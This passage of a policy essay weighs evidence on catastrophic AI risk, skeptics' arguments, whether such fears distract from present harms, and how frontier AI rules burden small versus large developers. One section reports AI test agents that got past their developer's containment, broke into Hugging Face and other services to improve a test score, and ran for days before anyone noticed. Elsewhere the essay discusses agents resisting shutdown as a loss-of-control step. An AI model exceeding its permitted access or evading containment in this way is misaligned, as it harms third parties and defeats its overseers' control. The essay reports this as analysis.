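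AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first scouting to full takeover. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves the computers that run physical equipment (operational technology). A month later, a newer version finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

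These networks were easier targets than most important real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and town governments have systems that are closer to the small, weakly defended kind.

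The same skill helps defenders, since anyone who finds a flaw can also fix it. Anthropic therefore gave access first to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. On October 6 it expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals access to its strongest models with fewer restrictions. This approach depends on defenders repairing important software before attackers get a comparable model. Even after maintainers fix the flaws, systems that nobody updates stay vulnerable.

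### The break-in at Hugging Face

The biology trials and Mythos tests measure what a person could do with a model. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, raised a different concern because nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, with some safeguards switched off so that a test would show the models' full ability.

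Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines between July 11 and 13, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, told Hugging Face the next day, and made the incident public on July 21. Hugging Face had warned of a breach by then, and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes days of speculation about an outside AI agent. Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reported that the agents had reached four other public services.

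OpenAI published a technical report in August and called the incident a "warning shot." It promised stricter limits on network access, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

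People can reasonably disagree about how much the incident shows about loss of control. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the attack. On this reading, the agents had no larger aim, and better containment would have stopped them. But they got through controls that a leading company had designed to hold them, and they finished almost a week before the company noticed. An agent that pursues a narrow goal this persistently can do damage without hostile intentions.

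The incident also matters for how rules are designed, whichever interpretation is right. The research model that did most of the damage was not on sale, so a law that covers models only once a company releases them would have applied too late.

### The steps that remain inferred

None of this evidence covers the whole path from a capable model to a catastrophe. The biology trials test planning and some laboratory skills, but an attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, complete the work from start to finish and release something that spreads. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, and warn against concluding that their participants could have run their own project. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or obtaining biological materials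 by itself.

The case for catastrophic risk in cybersecurity depends on whether break-ins could lead to deaths on a large scale. Attacks on hospitals can already kill people, but to kill very large numbers, an attack would probably have to disable something like electricity or water over a wide area and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. AISI's Cooling Tower simulation is relevant to whether an attack could disable such a system, but AISI's simulations had no defenders and did not test recovery.

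The gap between current evidence and catastrophe is larger for loss of control. Agents that break into a company for a better test score would have to pursue some goal for much longer, resist attempts to shut them down and acquire enough resources to survive without their developer. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can evade controls for a few days. The claim that more capable systems would do the rest is a prediction, based partly on theories of how AI training shapes goals.

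Forecasts are one way to fill such gaps. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters," people with strong forecasting records. Before seeing the results of Active Site's trial, the median respondent put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. An outbreak counted as major if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the definition included laboratory accidents. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

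Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, the median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Thirty of them did not change their estimates. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded and 5% of those without it did, respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7%. They thus expected a fivefold increase in success to slightly more than double the risk, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles.

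These numbers warrant some caution. The respondents had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure, and the virologists were furthest off. The trial's result could be used to check that prediction, but a single year's outcome would provide almost no check on a 0.3% forecast, since the outbreak will very probably not happen whether the true risk is 0.03% or 3%.

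Estimates of extinction risk are weaker still. In a survey of machine learning researchers that both sides often cite, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European group AlgorithmWatch, objects that such figures are personal judgments about unprecedented events, treated as if they were measured frequencies. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a confident estimate that the risk is zero.

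The wording of a survey question also matters. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as the AI risk that worries him most, because misinformation is already here. If only a few researchers name extinction as their top worry, that does not mean the others consider it very unlikely. To learn how likely researchers think extinction is, a survey has to ask them directly.

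### The skeptics' case

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, makes one of the most detailed arguments against extinction warnings. In it, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, all AI researchers and one of them a vice president at Google, accept that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance through a faulty system connected to nuclear weapons. But they doubt that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, would wipe out humanity on its own.

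The main reason Richards and colleagues give is that people would have several chances to stop an AI from destroying humanity. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips, mines and repairs, so a system that destroyed humanity would destroy its own support. It could do without people only after machines ran the whole chain from mining to chip factories, which would take a long time and be hard to miss. An AI could use weapons of mass destruction only if governments gave it control of them or if it manipulated people into helping. Richards and colleagues think the best protection against manipulation is to fight the scams and false information that people face today.

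Richards and colleagues also compare the case for making the risk of extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice. Governments do not apply it to asteroid strikes, on which they spend relatively little, and they devote more to likelier problems such as climate change. Richards and colleagues would let research on extinction continue, but they reject giving the risk the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

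The argument that AI depends on people still has force in 2026, since no AI system can build power plants or chip factories without them. But it concerns machines that act against humanity on their own, and does little to ease the fear that a human attacker will use AI to make a pathogen. It also depends on people noticing each warning and responding. OpenAI took six days to notice a break-in by its own agents during a test it was running, although many people would notice a fully automated mining industry.

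Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offer a broader skeptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because factories had to reorganize before they gained much from it. They argue that AI research may move quickly, but organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives society time to adapt. They therefore favor policies that build resilience, such as stronger defenses against attacks from any source, over attempts to restrict AI to a few trusted actors, which they say would concentrate power.

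Events since then support parts of both sides. AISI's results show hacking ability rising within months, and criminals can adopt a new tool without waiting for corporate purchasing approval. Yet the response to Mythos Preview relied heavily on resilience, with maintainers fixing software and AISI urging organizations to install updates and control access. Anthropic also withheld the model from the public to give those defenders a head start, the kind of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The two approaches worked together in this case, though only because one company decided who received access.

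### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, presents the editorial as part of a wider push to remove extinction from the discussion. Several critics shared the editorial's concern. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), the researcher Timnit Gebru considers the extinction story a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use it to appear responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause.

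This "distraction hypothesis" combines several claims. Warnings of catastrophe might make the public worry less about present harms, use up legislators' time, or redirect money and researchers. Each could be true without the others, and only the claim about public worry has been tested directly by experiment.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various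 outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how serious they would be.

As expected, the catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the distraction hypothesis were right. The increase in the third experiment was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

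One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this. It found an increase of 0.11 points, well within chance. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Together, the experiments make a strong distraction effect on public opinion unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines.

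The experiments cannot settle whether talk of catastrophic risk displaces attention to present harms within institutions. A person filling in a rating scale can give every danger a nine, but a committee chair who schedules a hearing on biological weapons has one less day for a hearing on chatbots. Funders face the same constraint with money. Years of news coverage might also affect people differently from a few minutes of reading. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, notes that the experiments leave open how talk of catastrophe affects official agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

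Government action since 2023 offers some evidence on whether concern about catastrophic risk displaces work on present harms. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. President Biden's executive order on AI that October addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 also deals with a present harm. Nobody knows whether Congress would have passed more such laws if it had heard less about extinction, but laws on catastrophic risk can hardly have taken their place.

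The best counterexample is Britain's November 2023 AI summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe. The organizers explained that other national and international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That division of labor is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but a summit of national leaders attracts far more attention.

Loi and colleagues also point to influence inside legislatures. A fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, a large donor to AI safety research, placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The example shows that the donor gained access to an important office. Showing that this access distracted the office from present harms would also require evidence that it dropped or delayed a measure on them as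 a result.

Funding for groups that work on present harms grew in 2023. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. These sums are smaller than the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, by AlgorithmWatch's count. Whether safety research took money from other causes depends on what the donor would otherwise have funded, which might have had nothing to do with AI.

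Public interest did not shift away from present harms either. After the extinction warnings of spring 2023, Google searches for "algorithmic bias" increased, and several well-known critics of present harms gained Twitter followers faster than before. This is weak evidence, because interest in all aspects of AI was growing. The attention to extinction may have slightly reduced searches about copyright.

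Environmentalism is a less useful comparison for the AI debate than people sometimes suggest. Environmental activists seldom complain that fear of runaway climate change distracts from today's pollution, but most people who worry about one also worry about the other, which is much less true of AI's present harms and catastrophic risks. And some environmentalists who care mainly about vanishing habitats do resent how much attention climate change receives.

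Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, measured research priorities by searching the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. Papers on safety rose from about 600 to more than 2,000 a year, and two topics were still the most common: false information, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious use, which includes biological weapons as well as child abuse images and cybersecurity, came third with far fewer papers.

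They also found that only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health, even though lawsuits over chatbots and suicide had made that danger public. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several causes for this neglect, including companies' commercial interests, the difficulty of measuring such harm, and academics' tendency to follow the industry. If they are right, talking less about extinction would do little to increase this research.

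Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks it has not held up, either as a claim about individual opinions or as one about the coalitions that influence policy. He sees the 2023 executive order as one of many cases in which people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

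AlgorithmWatch still sees a conflict. Loi and colleagues agree that work on present harms and work on future harms could in theory support each other, but they argue that this breaks down when people follow longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Someone who counts trillions of possible future lives will always rank a small reduction in the risk of extinction above any present injustice, which leaves no room for compromise.

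The criticism is right about the arguments it targets, but many arguments for binding rules do not depend on the far future. A legislator can want protection against an engineered epidemic or an attack on the power grid simply because voters might die. AlgorithmWatch also argues that attention to distant dangers suits AI companies because it does not threaten their current profits. This argument was more convincing when the group published its paper in September 2025 than a year later, when fear of catastrophe had led to proposals that would let governments block the companies' best models.

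Many measures address both present harms and catastrophic risk. If companies must report serious incidents, regulators can learn about a suicidal teenager and an escaped agent through the same channel. Software updates stop ordinary ransomware gangs as well as attackers who use Mythos-class models. Inspectors who can examine a company's internal tests could look for both discrimination and dangerous biological knowledge, if the law gives them enough staff and a mandate to do both.

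Other measures do conflict. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on open release, meant to prevent an uncontrollable AI, could hinder rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Legislators would still have to choose between these measures even if they had unlimited time to consider both dangers.

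## How compliance costs fall on large and small developers

Rules for frontier developers mostly require documents, tests and audits. A company has to write a safety plan whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so much of the expense does not grow with sales. If F is this fixed cost per year and R is annual revenue, then

share of revenue spent on compliance = F / R

If F is $10 million, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so the same $10 million would be about 0.015% of its revenue. The smaller company would spend a share 136 times as large.

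The $10 million figure is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If compliance costs $1 million, it would take 0.2% of the smaller company's revenue and hardly affect it, but at $50 million it would take 10%, a larger share than many companies earn in profit.

No government appears to have published an estimate of what a frontier developer spends to comply with the new American laws. The closest official figures cover other rules. When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Together, those costs are 5% to 9% of the system's estimated price of about €170,000. In 2019, economists working for California's Department of Justice put the initial cost of the state's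 consumer privacy law at $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. On those figures, a larger company would pay more in total but far less per employee, with a company of 10,000 people paying $200 each compared with $5,000 each at a company of ten.

F should also include only what a company spends because of the rule. Anthropic described SB 53, California's frontier safety law, as formalizing practices that responsible labs already followed voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while heavier versions failed. A company that already publishes a safety framework may need only some extra legal work, whereas a newcomer has to build the whole program. The gap in burden between them may therefore be wider than F / R suggests.

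### When an incumbent profits from a costly rule

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its rivals more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman modeled this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), with one dominant company competing against many small ones. A new cost makes the small companies charge more or sell less, which lets the dominant company charge more too. The dominant company gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost, even if the small companies stay in business.

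For a fixed cost such as an audit, a simpler version of the condition is enough:

m × ΔR > F

Here ΔR is the yearly revenue the incumbent wins from rivals because of the rule, and m is the profit it makes on each extra dollar of revenue. If m is 40% and F is $10 million, the incumbent gains once ΔR passes $25 million. That is less than 0.04% of $68 billion, so Anthropic could profit from the rule if it drove one modest competitor out of the market.

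Kahn reports that Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. The unequal burden of compliance makes this economically possible, but only if the rule applies to Anthropic's rivals and customers switch because of it. A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a rival that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. The incumbent benefits mainly when a rival closes, decides not to enter the market, or cuts its research budget to pay for compliance. The largest companies can gain little from each other this way, because $10 million is trivial to all of them.

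### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

The best-measured parallel is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these vendors for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

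*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. It also found that every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its share grew.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) used data on companies in 61 countries and 34 industries. It found that profits fell by about 8% at companies exposed to the GDPR, and by almost twice as much at small technology companies. Large technology companies were barely affected, as F / R would predict. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the market after the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that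 left had few users. The drop in launches probably matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which new app will become popular.

These results show that a costly rule can favor large companies, but they may be a poor guide to AI law. The GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, while most frontier AI rules exempt smaller ones. The GDPR also made it riskier for websites to share data with outsiders, so they tended to keep the vendors they knew best, and this part of its effect had little to do with paperwork. Rules on frontier models do not restrict data sharing in that way, though something similar could happen if hospitals and banks decide that only a well-known developer is safe to buy from.

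The markets also differ. Thousands of small vendors sold services to websites, and legal costs could put one out of business. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can spend far more on computing than on lawyers.

### Whom the laws and proposals cover

A coverage threshold is the level of revenue, spending or computing power above which a rule applies. Lawmakers measure computing power by the number of arithmetic operations used in training (10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with an earlier federal draft, and Counsel Stack reproduces California's definitions. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tier below.

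| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, frontier developers | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Also publish and follow a safety framework, reviewed yearly |
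| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar lines for computing power and revenue | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file ownership information |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Roughly, models trained with more than 10²³ operations; no revenue line | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
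| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text), frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
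| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | More than 10²⁵ operations, and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Safety framework, risk reports every six months, reports on new models, an independent evaluator, a security program, incident reports within 15 days |

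The FRONTIER Act rows follow the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and may not match the revised bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the revision the least prescriptive of three serious federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. They also report that it no longer overrides stronger state laws, as the July version would have done. A developer may therefore have to meet both federal and state rules. The duties overlap, so a second safety framework costs less than the first, but the developer still has to track each deadline and definition. These costs, too, are largely the same for small and large developers.

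The compute thresholds correspond to very different training costs. If a company rents chips at $2 an hour and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. At the same prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²³ cost only $139,000.

The European rules therefore reach much smaller companies than the American ones. A start-up with modest seed funding could afford a model above the lower European threshold, and $100,000 of legal work would nearly double the cost of its project. The EU reduces this burden by exempting many open-weight models from the first two duties in the table. CSIS concludes that Europe's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law, so they impose more on small companies but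 also provide broader protection.

Penalties can be regressive too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.0015% for one that earns $68 billion. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million option raises the ceiling for small companies. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is 15% of turnover instead of 3%. Anthropic (2026) proposes penalties that grow with global revenue, which would put more of the burden on large companies like itself.

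### Whether exemptions favor challengers

In his August post, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors." His example was SB 53, which he said completely exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. In an earlier statement, he described the exemption in nearly the same way and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it.

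The law exempts less than that, because the state laws use revenue only to define a *large* frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. A company with $100 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish transparency reports and report incidents. Few companies that small can pay for such a model from sales, but a laboratory with no product yet could easily pay for one with money from rich investors.

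Amodei is right, however, that the duties do not apply to most start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz says it has met thousands of start-ups that build applications on open language models. Companies like these do not train models using anywhere near 10²⁶ operations, so they are not required to have a safety framework or an audit.

The firm's op-ed, first published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024, is an early statement of the "Little Tech" objection. Its immediate target was a federal advisory board that had 22 members, none from start-ups, and no power to impose compliance costs. But the firm also made a broader argument, relevant to thresholds, that large companies can praise open models in public because they know the requirements will begin once such a model becomes a competitive threat. The firm again has a stake in the argument, but thresholds do exempt a challenger while it is behind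 and remove the exemption as it catches up. Supporters of the rules want this because a model as capable as the leaders' may also be as dangerous.

The harm to the challenger depends on what it must pay at that point. One way to qualify under Anthropic's framework is to spend $1 billion a year on AI research, and a $10 million testing program would add 1% to that spending. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that only wealthy companies, such as Anthropic, could afford independent testing, but a company with that research budget is already wealthy. Testing would have to cost many times more than $10 million before the expense determined whether such a company could compete.

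Delay could cost more than the testing. The newsletter amuse on X acknowledges that the FRONTIER Act would not send "a garage lab" to a licensing board, but raises the concern that there may be too few qualified assessors. A laboratory that spends $20 million a month would spend $60 million, or six times the assumed F, if it had to wait three months for an assessor before releasing a model. An incumbent facing the same delay could still sell its older models.

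Whether a shortage of assessors would have this effect depends on whether the law requires an audit before release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a yearly audit, not one that a developer must pass before each release. A late audit would therefore expose a developer to fines without automatically delaying its product, though at up to $1 million per violation per day, the fines could soon exceed the cost of the audit. If a law required approval before release, the same shortage would delay products and developers would lose sales.

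The low compliance costs that make such rules harmless to Anthropic also weaken Amodei's stronger claim, that the rules actively favor challengers. If compliance takes 0.015% of an incumbent's revenue, an exempt rival gains a cost advantage of 0.015%, which no customer will notice. The exemptions spare small companies a real burden, but they don't help them catch up. To do that, a rule would have to slow the leaders' research or delay their best models. Some measures in Amodei's November 30 outline, as Common Dreams summarizes it, could do this, including risk assessments before training and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor.

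### Companies just above a threshold

Under a single revenue threshold of $500 million, a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on a full set of new duties. If those duties cost $10 million and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in revenue to recover that cost. Companies with revenue between $500 million and $550 million would have been better off staying below the threshold.

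Rules that apply only above a certain size can distort how companies grow. In France, several labor laws begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found unusually many French companies with just under 50.

A fast-growing AI developer is less likely to limit its growth to stay under the threshold. If its revenue grows tenfold in a year, it goes from $500 million to $550 million in about two weeks. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that crosses the threshold during 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028, when it may already be several times bigger. The incentive to stay small is stronger for a slow-growing company, or for one whose owner could split it up. Lawmakers anticipated such splits by counting the revenue of affiliates, which are companies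 under common control.

SB 53 counts revenue from all sources. The drawback is that a carmaker with $50 billion in sales that trains one large model counts as a large frontier developer even if it earns nothing from AI. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, so it would cover the carmaker only if the company also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The FRONTIER Act's tiers replace one large increase in obligations with several smaller ones, but its revenue thresholds are low. The $50 million that helps define a large developer is a three-year total, or about $17 million a year. A $10 million compliance program would take 60% of a year's revenue at that threshold. But the same company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI over the three years, or about $333 million a year. That money would come mostly from investors, so revenue is a misleading measure of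 the burden. The program would cost 3% of a year's AI spending.

Requiring a company to meet both the revenue and spending tests also leaves a gap. A laboratory could spend $5 billion in three years, sell nothing, and remain in the lowest tier, with no safety framework or audit. Anthropic's framework closes the gap by covering a company that meets either test. This protects the public better, since an unreleased model can still escape or reach people who would misuse it, but it also covers new companies before they have any revenue.

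### Costs that reach customers

Developers can pass compliance costs on to the companies that use their models, and a large developer can do so with a tiny price increase. If Anthropic recovered the whole $10 million from customers, a start-up that pays it $10,000 a month would pay about $1.50 more a month. A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to charge the same customer $200 more, and might absorb the cost instead to avoid losing business to Anthropic.

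Developers can also pass duties on to their customers directly. According to CSIS, SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations only on model developers, whereas California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power. But a developer that must manage risk has reason to control how customers use its model, such as by checking their identity or limiting certain requests. A small company may find such terms more burdensome than a higher price, and it has little power to negotiate them.

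A company that modifies someone else's model could legally become a developer. The European Commission's guidelines treat it as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and its duties then cover only what it changed. Ordinary fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, uses far less. In the United States, SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act count both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but neither makes clear whether a company must count training that someone else did. Regulators would probably not pursue a ten-person start-up for fine-tuning a giant open-weight model, but a careful investor may still want a lawyer's opinion before investing.

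### Thresholds that move

Start-ups also have reason to ask whether an exemption will last, because proposals have both widened and narrowed them. Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal set its revenue threshold at around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By June 2026 the company had raised it to $500 million. In Congress, the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, exempted developers with $50 million or less in revenue from its frontier rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, dropped that exemption for the lowest tier, so a developer with $40 million in revenue and a large enough model went from having no proposed duties to having two within weeks.

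After a law passes, the power to change its thresholds matters more than their initial levels. The July FRONTIER Act lets the responsible official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, and changes take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This would prevent the regulator from gradually extending the law to small developers, though a later Congress could still do so. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, without a rule that they can only go up.

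As chips get better, each computing operation gets cheaper, so smaller companies can afford training runs that cross a fixed compute threshold. If the price halves every two years, the $139 million training run would cost about $35 million after four. Unless officials raised the threshold, transparency rules written for the largest companies would then apply to companies a quarter as rich.

Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and its developer would have no obligations under SB 53. That helps challengers, but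 it also means a developer could release a model as dangerous as today's best without a safety report. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could not lower the threshold to cover such a model.

Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. That threshold would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. Even exempt developers would therefore have to pay for testing.

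## How companies influence rules, regulators and auditors

Long before AI, economists were asking why companies might welcome regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly serves their interests. A government can subsidize an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and the industry can repay politicians with votes and money. Customers lose, but each loses too little to hire a lobbyist and fight the rule. For example, a rule that moves $1 from each of 100 million customers to five companies gives each company $20 million, so the companies will pay lobbyists to defend it.

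People now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favor large companies. For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines work. Large companies can afford this far more easily than small innovators can, but few people would abolish drug trials for that reason.

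Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added sincere campaigners to the theory. While reviewing proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close.

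The R Street Institute, an American think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which implies that the leading developers are like the bootleggers who profited from those bans. The comparison explains how such a coalition could form, but not whether the safety advocates are right about the risks. A Sunday ban could prevent drunk driving even if bootleggers profited from it. One company can also fill both roles if its staff sincerely fear a catastrophe and its shareholders would profit from the rules meant to prevent it.

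*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Showing that a company had a motive is therefore not enough to show capture. Lobbying for a good law does not count, and neither does a bad law that industry did not influence. *AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which powerful organizations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for this kind of capture. Wei and colleagues' definition also covers companies that persuade a government to do too little.

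### The channels of influence

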